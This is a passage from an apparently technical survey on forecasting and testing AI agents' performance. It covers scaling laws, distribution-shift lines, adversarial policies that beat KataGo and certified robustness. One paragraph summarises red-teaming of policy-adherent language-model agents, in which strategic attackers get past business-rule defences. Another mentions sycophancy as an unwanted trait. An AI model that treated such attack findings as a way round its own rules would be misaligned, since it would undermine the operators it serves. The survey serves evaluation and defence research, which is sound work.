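A related method, multilevel splitting, approaches a rare failure in stages. The tester finds runs that come fairly close to a collision, restarts the simulation from them, keeps the new runs that come closer, and repeats. If there are six stages and one run in ten passes each, the failure rate is one in a million, but the tester may need only thousands of runs to estimate it. The method requires a measure of closeness that leads towards the failures in question, and a language model may delete the wrong file without any earlier sign that the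 tester could measure.

O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) used importance sampling to test a complete driving policy in simulated highway traffic, and needed 2 to 20 times fewer simulations than with ordinary sampling. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues trained a network on the mistakes of earlier, weaker versions of an agent to predict failures, then used the predictions to choose test situations. For simulated driving and a simulated humanoid, they estimated failure rates in minutes to hours rather than days. Their method assumes that a strong agent still fails in some of the situations where its weaker versions failed. Both methods estimate how often an agent fails, whereas a search for the worst case can find a failure without showing how common it is.

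With language models, a tester can often estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a question even when the model has not given one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) collected these probabilities for a limited set of questions and used the pattern among the largest of them to predict the largest probability in a much bigger set. The predictions held up for sets up to 1,000 times as large. They rely on the pattern continuing beyond the tested range and on later questions coming from the same distribution as the tested ones.

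## Forecasting performance on tasks that were not tested

Agents' performance can be laid out in a table with a row for every agent, a column for every task and a success rate in each cell. Testing fills in only a small part of this table. Several methods estimate the missing cells from the known ones, and their reliability depends largely on which cells are missing. When many agents have tried a task, their results are a good guide to how the next agent will do on it. A forecast for a task that no agent has tried must rely on results from other tasks, and there is usually less reason to trust it.

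### Accuracy on the line

Learning theory bounds limit how much accuracy can fall under a distribution shift, but they rarely predict the actual fall. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a much more precise pattern, mostly in image classifiers. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on an ordinary test against its accuracy on shifted data.

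The points form a straight line after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the matching point on the standard normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842 and 95% becomes 1.645. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to gain. With Φ⁻¹ for the transform, the line is

Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy)

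Suppose the intercept a is −0.5 and the slope b is 0.8. For a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.842 − 0.5 = 0.173, which converts back to 57% accuracy under the shift. For a model with 95% in-distribution accuracy, it is 0.816, or 79%. The shift therefore lowers accuracy by 23 points for the weaker model and 16 for the better one.

Some of the real fits are very close. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the line had an R² of 0.997 across 1,060 models, including both old methods such as nearest neighbours and modern networks. Longer training, more data of the same kind or a different model size moved a model along the same line. Anyone who has labelled shifted data and a range of existing models can therefore fit the line once, then use a new model's ordinary test score to forecast its score on the shifted data.

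This seems to conflict with the results of D'Amour and colleagues, whose 50 copies of one classifier scored nearly the same on the standard test but differently on pixelated images. Part of the explanation is that R² compares deviations from the line with the whole range of scores. If models range from 30% to 95%, deviations of two or three points barely lower R². The line is useful for separating weak models from strong ones, but much less useful for choosing between models with similar scores.

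Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears in a simplified case, where a linear classifier separates two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and moves them in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever a given classifier relies on, so the move affects all classifiers about equally. The result is close to a line with slope α/γ. The proof assumes that the direction is independent of the classifiers. If someone chooses the shift to cause errors, or if it breaks a shortcut the classifiers rely on, there is no reason to expect a line.

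The linear relationship between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on a new one can fail even without an adversary. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for cancer detection, models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. When random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, a linear fit between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the noisy ones had an R² of only 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise with the same statistical structure as the images.

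Pretraining can also change the line. On wildlife photographs, models pretrained on other images followed a different line from models trained from scratch, but on satellite images both followed the same line. Since today's general agents start from broad pretraining, a line fitted to earlier agents may not apply to a new one. Lines can still appear after fine-tuning, and *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found them even for unwanted traits such as sycophancy.

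### Agreement between models

Measuring the line requires correct answers for the shifted data, which may be expensive to collect. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to estimate it without them. The tester takes a collection of neural networks and counts how often each pair gives the same answer, first on ordinary data and then on shifted data, which does not require knowing the correct answers. When accuracy follows a line, agreement follows one with nearly the same slope and intercept. The tester can therefore fit the agreement line and use it to forecast a model's accuracy on the shifted data from its known in-distribution accuracy.

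The published slopes and intercepts allow a comparison of the two lines for a hypothetical model with 80% in-distribution accuracy:

| Shifted data | Forecast from the accuracy line | Forecast from the agreement line |
|---|---|---|
| New version of ImageNet | 69% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 64% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 68% | 69% |
| Satellite images from later years | 74% | 75% |

The full algorithm of Baek and colleagues had an average error of at most two points on data sets where agreement followed a line. On the tissue images, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, so a tester could have seen from the agreement on unlabelled images that the forecast was doubtful.

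The method needs unlabelled examples of the new task and several networks that differ enough from each other. The second requirement is harder to meet with large pretrained models, because copies fine-tuned from the same model may make nearly the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that giving each copy a different random final layer before fine-tuning restores the pattern, but that changing only the order of the training data does not do so reliably.

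A more basic problem is that models can agree because they share an error. If every copy of a skin-cancer classifier relies on a doctor's ink marks, the copies will continue to agree on pictures without ink, even when they are wrong. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) shows this effect in experiments. Agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly unless the training data contained a misleading correlation. In that case, both followed a moon-shaped curve, and the curve for agreement lay above the one for accuracy, so a forecast based on agreement would have been too optimistic.

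### When better scores predict worse ones

The line can also slope downwards, so that models with higher ordinary scores do worse on the new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports such cases on Camelyon17 and on four of five other data sets, although an earlier large study had found none. It also identifies overlooked examples in published results. The trend was reversed in tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where the shifts were severe, but was positive as usual in question-answering tests, where the shifts were milder.

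Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify one cause in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a clue to the correct label, and mislabelled many of the images. Among networks that had memorised every label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy outside the distribution. To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use some irrelevant detail that distinguishes that image from others. Relying on such details does little harm on familiar data but can cause errors when the details change. The trend was positive without wrong labels. With them, it was still positive, though weaker, if training stopped before the network had memorised everything.

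More training data does not always improve out-of-distribution accuracy. In a simple linear version of the problem, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger noisy training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because they also contained more wrong labels to memorise.

A reversed trend can also hide inside a positive one. Suppose that model B beats model A on the ordinary test, and a new hospital has two groups of patients:

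| | Share of patients | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 75% | 72% | 70% |
| Group 2 | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Everyone | 100% | 69% | 75% |

Model B is better on average, as the line would predict, but worse for three patients in four. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in chest X-rays. Across 1,800 models, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on X-rays from a new hospital system was 0.86, but it was −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 new X-rays.

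A program found this subset by searching for images on which the correlation was as low as possible. Three checks suggest that the search did not create the reversal. The reversal also appeared in models that the search had not used, randomly chosen subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one. The size of the subset varied a great deal, however, and in a collection of drawings and photographs a comparable reversal covered only 6% of the images. The search also needs correct answers for the new data, so it can reveal a hidden reversal but can't be used to predict one.

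*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the line is common partly because of how researchers choose their tests. Most popular benchmarks do not change the misleading correlations that a model could have learned. In the corridor example, this would be like repainting the walls but always leaving the lamp and mat at the same door. A good fit on such benchmarks is sound evidence about repainted corridors but no evidence about corridors where the lamp and mat are apart.

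### Forecasting from scale

Developers of language models often want to forecast a model they have not trained yet. For the loss, this works well. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, use the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The developer estimates the other five numbers from small models and then enters the size of the large one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power, and the forecast was accurate.

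Users care about tasks rather than loss, and task scores are much less regular than loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters could hardly do three-digit addition. The paper called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

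Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come largely from the way researchers score the answers. If an answer consists of k tokens, a model gets each right with probability p, and only a completely correct answer counts, the score is about pᵏ. A steady improvement in p then looks like a sudden jump:

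| Chance of getting one token right | Answers of 5 tokens | Answers of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's improvement looked smooth. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a strict enough score.

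This explains many of the jumps, but strict scores are still legitimate. A bank transfer with one wrong digit is a failure, and the right-hand column applies to an agent that must complete 20 steps in a row. The argument helps forecasters because p may improve measurably in small models long before complete answers do. However, partial credit does not always reveal early progress. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scores.

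Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for a different reason, which Schaeffer and colleagues described in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model gets a question right if it gives the right option more probability than any wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 20% and the most probable wrong one 10%, while a larger model gives the same two options 30% and 35%. The larger model gives the right option more probability, as a scaling law might predict, but gets the question wrong. A forecast of the score therefore also has to predict the probability of each wrong option, and these probabilities follow scale less closely.

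*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results and found that task scores followed a simple, predictable trend with scale in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes, such as measuring the loss on a different data set, could make a predictable trend unpredictable. OpenAI did successfully predict GPT-4's results on a selection of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But its GPT-4 report also mentions a task on which models had been getting worse with size until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

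A developer can also extrapolate from the scores of existing models instead of training a series of small ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, summarised the standard benchmark results of about 100 public models in a few general measures of capability. With these measures, they could predict some supposedly emergent abilities, and GPT-4's performance as an agent, from the results of weaker models. The method still requires results from weaker models on the task in question.

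### Forecasting from what a task demands

Forecasting an agent's performance on an untested task requires a description that also applies to tested tasks, such as how difficult they are. A benchmark's average score is too crude for this because it doesn't show how performance varies with difficulty. Suppose two agents each solve half of a test made up equally of easy and hard tasks. The first solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, while the second solves half of each. If 80% of the tasks they face in use are hard, the first agent will succeed 20% of the time and the second 50%. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue formally that an average cannot predict performance once the mix of difficulties changes, so an evaluation should record how success falls as difficulty rises.

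Difficulty also has several dimensions. A question may require a lot of chemistry but hardly any arithmetic. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. The last scale is useful because getting ten simple sums all right is harder than getting one right, although it requires no more mathematical ability.

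In a well-known puzzle, for example, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A language model used the written instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and estimated each model's ability on each scale from how its success declined as the demand increased. In their simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict failure, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. For actual forecasts, they trained a small predictor for each model that estimates the chance of a correct answer from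 a question's ratings.

*Predicting and Explaining AI Model Performance*, a 2025 article by Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reports that these forecasts were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to judge alone, because always predicting success for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly would give 80% accuracy. The comparison with other predictors is more informative. The ratings gave better forecasts than two less transparent methods, one based on numerical summaries of the question's text and one on a fine-tuned language model. Their advantage was clearest on tasks and whole benchmarks that the predictor had not seen. This is the best evidence so far that shared scales allow results in one column of the table to inform forecasts for another, but forecasts can beat other methods on new benchmarks and still not be accurate enough to rely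 on.

The scales rate a question's demands using instructions written by people, and these ratings may not match what is hard for a model. For example, the small GPT solved nearly every scrambled 15 puzzle but failed on a board one move from the solution, which would be rated easier on almost any scale of demands. The scale for unusual questions might catch such a case, but only if whoever applies it knows what the model's training data contained. The questions in this study also had single answers that could be marked right or wrong, so the results are weaker evidence about agents whose early actions change what they face later.

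### Forecasting how an agent's run will end

The record of an agent's actions and observations during a run might help to predict the outcome. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) built a predictor that uses such records. They recorded three language models attempting every selected task 50 times each, on three benchmarks covering customer service, calling software functions and interviewing simulated patients. They kept only tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

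The predictor uses an existing text model to convert each action and observation into a list of numbers. A small transformer, the encoder, then condenses the whole run into a single point. The encoder is trained to place successful and failed runs far apart. For a new task, the predictor receives four successful and four failed runs and averages the points in each group. It predicts success for another run if that run's point is closer to the successful average.

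Gill and colleagues measured the results by AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When trained on runs from one language model and tested on runs from another, the predictor scored 0.795 on average. When trained on runs from two models, it scored 0.835 on the third, close to its score of roughly 0.86 on models it had trained on. The added runs came from the same set of tasks, so the variety of models probably caused the improvement.

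New benchmarks produced the opposite result. The researchers used an untrained encoder with random parameters as a baseline. It still does fairly well because it receives the text model's numbers and the eight labelled runs.

| Tested on | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained only on other benchmarks | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.923 | 0.763 to 0.816 | 0.829 |
| Function calling | 0.879 | 0.745 to 0.777 | 0.807 |
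| Patient interviews | 0.793 | 0.617 to 0.623 | 0.678 |

Training the encoder only on other benchmarks was worse in every case than leaving it random, and adding a second unrelated benchmark made little difference overall. The trained encoder had apparently learned signs of success specific to its training benchmarks and lost general information that the random encoder preserved. A single predictor trained on all three benchmarks did about as well as three specialised ones, so training on extra benchmarks did no harm as long as the target benchmark was included. With only three benchmarks, the study can't show whether training on 30 would help with a new one.

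This was also easier than forecasting performance on an untried task, since the predictor was given eight labelled runs of each new task and, in these tests, the whole run it had to judge. Another version judges unfinished runs and can stop an agent that is likely to fail. On customer service tasks, it made a confident prediction before the end in 45% of runs, and 84% of those predictions were correct.

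Part of the uncertainty comes from the agents themselves, which can diagnose the same patient interview correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. In a test on finished interviews, the same language model produced the final diagnosis ten more times for each interview. For the three main models, the ten diagnoses were all right or all wrong in only 40% to 61% of interviews. Even a predictor that used all the information in the interview would reach an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95 for these models. For a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the ten diagnoses were all right or all wrong in 95% of interviews and the limit was 0.99, so at least this source of uncertainty can shrink as models improve.

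### What people expect

Most users have no fitted line or set of ratings, so they try an agent on a few things and form an impression of what else it can do. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these impressions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people whether a question had been answered correctly and asked how this changed their expectations about a second question. They collected nearly 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks.

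People's judgements followed consistent patterns, which a trained language model could predict. Many of these patterns make sense when the judgement is about another person. Someone who can solve a problem in university physics can nearly always do simple arithmetic, but a language model that solves the physics problem may get the arithmetic wrong. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a smaller one on the questions people would choose to give it.

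For example, suppose that a correct answer scores 1 and a mistake scores −9, so using a model is worthwhile only on questions it gets right more than 90% of the time. A user who is impressed by a strong model's answers trusts it on a group of questions where its accuracy is 85%. The average score is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 9, a loss of 0.5 per question. A weaker model makes obvious mistakes early on, so the user doesn't give it those questions and loses nothing. If the user knew where the strong model's accuracy falls below 90%, they could avoid the loss from using it there, even without any improvement in the model.

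The models in the study are old, and the best current ones make far fewer mistakes on easy questions, scoring 96% to 98% on Humanity's First Exam. The gap between expected and actual performance may therefore be smaller now, or it may have moved to longer and harder tasks. The participants also judged from isolated answers. Someone who has worked with an agent for months has seen many of its failures and may forecast its performance better, at least on similar work.

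## Testing robustness to changed and hostile conditions

A forecast of average performance says little about the conditions in which an agent does worst. Suppose a tester runs a delivery robot in 50 warehouses that are equally common in use. It succeeds in 99.6% of attempts in 49 of them and in 20% of attempts in the last, which has a glossy floor. Its average is

(49 × 99.6% + 20%) / 50 = 98.0%

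The developer could truthfully report an average success rate of 98% even though the robot fails four times out of five on the glossy floor, because one warehouse in 50 can lower the average by at most two points.

### Average, worst case and opponent

"Robust" can refer to several claims, which need different tests. In the table, s(c) is the agent's success rate in condition c, and w(c) is how often that condition occurs in use.

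| Claim | Quantity | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does well on average over natural variation | Σ w(c) · s(c) | Sample conditions as often as they occur |
| It does acceptably in every listed condition | The lowest s(c) on the list | Test each condition separately |
| It withstands someone who looks for failures | The lowest s(c) that this person can bring about | Search for conditions in which it fails |

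When an agent is tested in many conditions, its lowest score is partly due to bad luck. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time in each of 50 conditions and the tester runs 20 trials per condition, the chance that at least one condition will show a success rate of 80% or less is better than even. The tester should therefore repeat the worst condition with new trials before reporting it.

### Changing one factor, then several

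The simplest robustness test changes one factor at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did with their two-armed robots. The results are worth reporting separately for each change, because an average success rate of 42% over five changes could mean 42% under each, or 70% under three and 0% under the other two.

Factors can also interact. A robot may recognise an unfamiliar cup in good light and a familiar cup in dim light, but not an unfamiliar cup in dim light. If five factors have four possible values each, there are 1,024 combinations, usually too many to test on a real robot. A well-known method uses only 16 combinations, chosen so that every pair of values from two different factors occurs together once. Changing one factor at a time from a normal setting also takes 16 tests, so covering the pairs requires no extra tests. However, a failure is harder to trace to its cause, and most combinations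 of values from three factors still go untested.

When an agent works with people, their behaviour can also vary, in more ways than anyone can list. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed the unit test, a small check with a known right answer, from software engineering. They used a version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. In one test, the agent's partner stands still, as if the player had left the keyboard, and the agent has to take over the partner's work. In another, the partner insists on delivering a soup and the agent has to get out of the way. Other tests put the agent in an odd place or give it the wrong object to hold. The researchers kept only situations in which a person could easily tell what the agent should do.

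None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-designed planning program scored 86% on unusual kitchen situations and 95% on unusual partners, so higher scores were possible.

When Knott and colleagues started training episodes from situations recorded in games between people, the agents' test scores mostly rose, but their average reward with a set of simulated partners stayed the same or fell. A developer who chose agents by average reward alone would have seen no benefit from this training. The researchers had first tried testing with real people, but human behaviour varied so much that they would have needed huge samples. They acknowledge that an agent could pass every test and still fail in situations that nobody thought of.

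### Interventions

A tester can investigate what a policy depends on by intervening on the environment, changing one feature and leaving the rest alone. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind did this with small simulated worlds in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020).

In one experiment, researchers trained two agents to find a reward at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze. During the first agent's training, the type of floor (grass or sand) always matched the side of the reward. The second agent trained on all combinations of floor and side. In mazes where the floor and reward still matched, both agents chose the correct side at least about 99% of the time. The researchers then moved the reward at random without changing the floor. The second agent still found it 99.6% of the time, but the first found it only about half the time because it had been following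 the floor.

Let R be the side of the reward, F the floor and T the side the agent chooses. Watching the agent in ordinary mazes gives

P(T | R) = Σ P(T | F, R) · P(F | R)

with the sum taken over the two types of floor. An intervention on the reward, written do(R), gives

P(T | do(R)) = Σ P(T | F, R) · P(F)

In ordinary mazes, P(F | R) is 1 for the matching floor and 0 for the other, so the agent's behaviour on a mismatched floor never affects the result. After the intervention, each floor has a weight of one half, so an agent that only follows the floor scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, or 50%.

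In another experiment, researchers trained two agents in a square room, one with rewards anywhere in the room and the other with rewards only in the southern quarter. They then took episodes from an ordinary test, with the reward in the south, and moved the reward.

| Position of the reward | Trained on the whole room | Trained on the south only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Moved within the south | 98.8% | 98.6% |
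| Moved to the west | 98.8% | 71.1% |
| Moved to the east | 98.7% | 50.7% |
| Moved to the north | 98.5% | 23.0% |

The ordinary test hardly distinguishes the agents. Even in a test with rewards spread evenly over the room, the second agent would score 61%, which doesn't match its success rate in any quarter. Déletang and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the range of conditions into parts, estimating success in each, and subdividing the parts where the agent does badly.

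Some interventions have to come in the middle of an attempt. In another maze, agents saw a cue at the start that determined whether they should turn left or right at the end. An agent without internal memory solved this almost perfectly by walking along the wall on the correct side, so its position stored the answer. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, it reached the correct end in 11% of runs after one cue and in under 1% after the other. An agent with internal memory was still right 99.6% of the time.

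These worlds are tiny, and interventions are easy in a simulator. The more important limitation is that a tester has to suspect that the agent relies on the floor before thinking to change it. Moving the reward shows that something is wrong with the first maze agent, but Déletang and colleagues note that finding the feature it relies on can be much harder.

### Opponents trained to beat a Go program

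A program can search for failures that no tester would suspect. The best-known example is *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), in which Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The researchers estimate that KataGo was much stronger than the best human players when it used 4,096 visits, a measure of how much it searches before each move.

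The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to the parameters. The adversary began against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved, because an untrained program would lose every game to the full version.

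The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that prevented this mistake, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the corrected program. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group.

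The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on expensive home computers. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats easily, so KataGo's record against ordinary players did not predict how it would do against the adversary.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the group. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

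Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Several years of ordinary games did not reveal it, even though they are a far larger sample than most testers could collect.

### Defences and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions containing such rings. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a new version, even when that version searched very little. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version when that version used 4,096 visits.

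Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continuing training on ring positions. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, in case the architecture's inductive bias caused the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

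| Defence | Visits per move by the defender | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The separate adversary hardly ever beat the program trained for nine rounds once that program searched more, whereas the original KataGo had lost almost every game at 4,096 visits. But no defence stopped every new adversary, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning how to defend against rings in general. The transformer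 lost too, so the original architecture is an unlikely cause of the weakness, while self-play training remains a plausible one.

The nine rounds illustrate that an unsuccessful attack is only as informative about robustness as the effort and skill behind it. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did rather badly against the versions they trained to beat, so those versions looked robust. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat all of those versions.

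For this reason, Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by how much computing power a successful attack takes. The separate adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues also ask whether the program makes losing mistakes that a person would avoid, and whether extra search during play can overcome the weakness. Learning to resist a fixed attack took little computing power, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. In the nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

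The weakness apparently persists. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo*, an interview with the program's creator, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best programs by playing chaotic, seemingly foolish moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. His remark is weak evidence by itself, but it matches what the expert on Wang's team did.

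Ordinary strong play achieves much less against KataGo. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). But Shin started with a two-stone advantage and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game he simplified the position early and protected his lead. A player who knew the trick could win even after giving KataGo nine stones, though the games involve different versions and settings of KataGo, so they are not a controlled comparison.

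KataGo has since adopted a transformer-based design. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary play, and the Go results give no reason to assume that KataGo also became more resistant to opponents trained to beat it.

### Attacks on other agents

Similar results exist for agents other than Go programs. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports attacks on agents that play the strategy game StarCraft II. With one existing defence, the agents won 82% of games without an attack and 44% under attack. Simply retraining the agents against their attackers did not protect them well either. Another defence could work, but only when one agent faced one attacker that the defender already knew.

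*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) compares ordinary and strategic users of language-model agents that have to follow a business's rules. With ordinary simulated users, the better defences kept their lead over repeated attempts. With attackers who planned around the rules, the differences between defences nearly disappeared, and within four attempts the attackers got past even the strongest one more than 80% of the time. Persistence explains part of this, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. If attempts were independent, a one-in-three chance on each would give about 80% over four. These agents date from mid-2025, so the percentage should not be applied to current ones. The finding more likely to last is that a defence that does better with ordinary users may not do better against strategic ones.

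Training an opponent takes a lot of computation, and the opponent may keep finding the same weakness. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a less computationally demanding method that searches for situations in which agents fail and needs no training. It uses quality-diversity search, a family of methods that keep the best result of each of many kinds rather than a single best result. This gives a developer a varied list of failures to repair, which the defences in Go lacked.

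### What a certificate proves

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the output. For an image classifier f, the usual form is

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image as a list of numbers, δ is the change and ε is the largest size of change that the proof covers. The size ‖δ‖ is often the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. Unlike a failed attack, the proof also covers changes that nobody has tried.

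One way to obtain such a proof for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system adds random noise to the image many times and gives the network's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, then no change smaller than

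R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform from the accuracy line. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. The tester has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of size 1.16, the certified limit, alters each number by 0.003 when spread evenly, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Changing every number by two brightness steps is still very hard to see, but it has a size of about 3 and exceeds the limit. Brightening the whole picture by a tenth of the scale is a change of size 39, more than 30 times the limit. The certificate therefore covers extremely faint patterns, including any that an attacker designs, but not ordinary changes in lighting such as dusk. It also proves only that the answer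 stays the same, so the answer could still be wrong.

For agents, a certificate has to cover a whole episode. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, extends smoothing to guarantee a minimum expected reward when an attacker alters the agent's observations by a limited total amount. In the taxonomy of shifts, the guarantee covers small changes to the observation mechanism, but not changes such as a slippery floor or an awkward partner.

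Proofs that an agent is robust to small input changes do not cover an opponent's legal moves in Go, where a single stone can decide the game and there is no useful notion of a small change. A comparable proof for KataGo would have to cover every strategy an opponent could follow, in a game with about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

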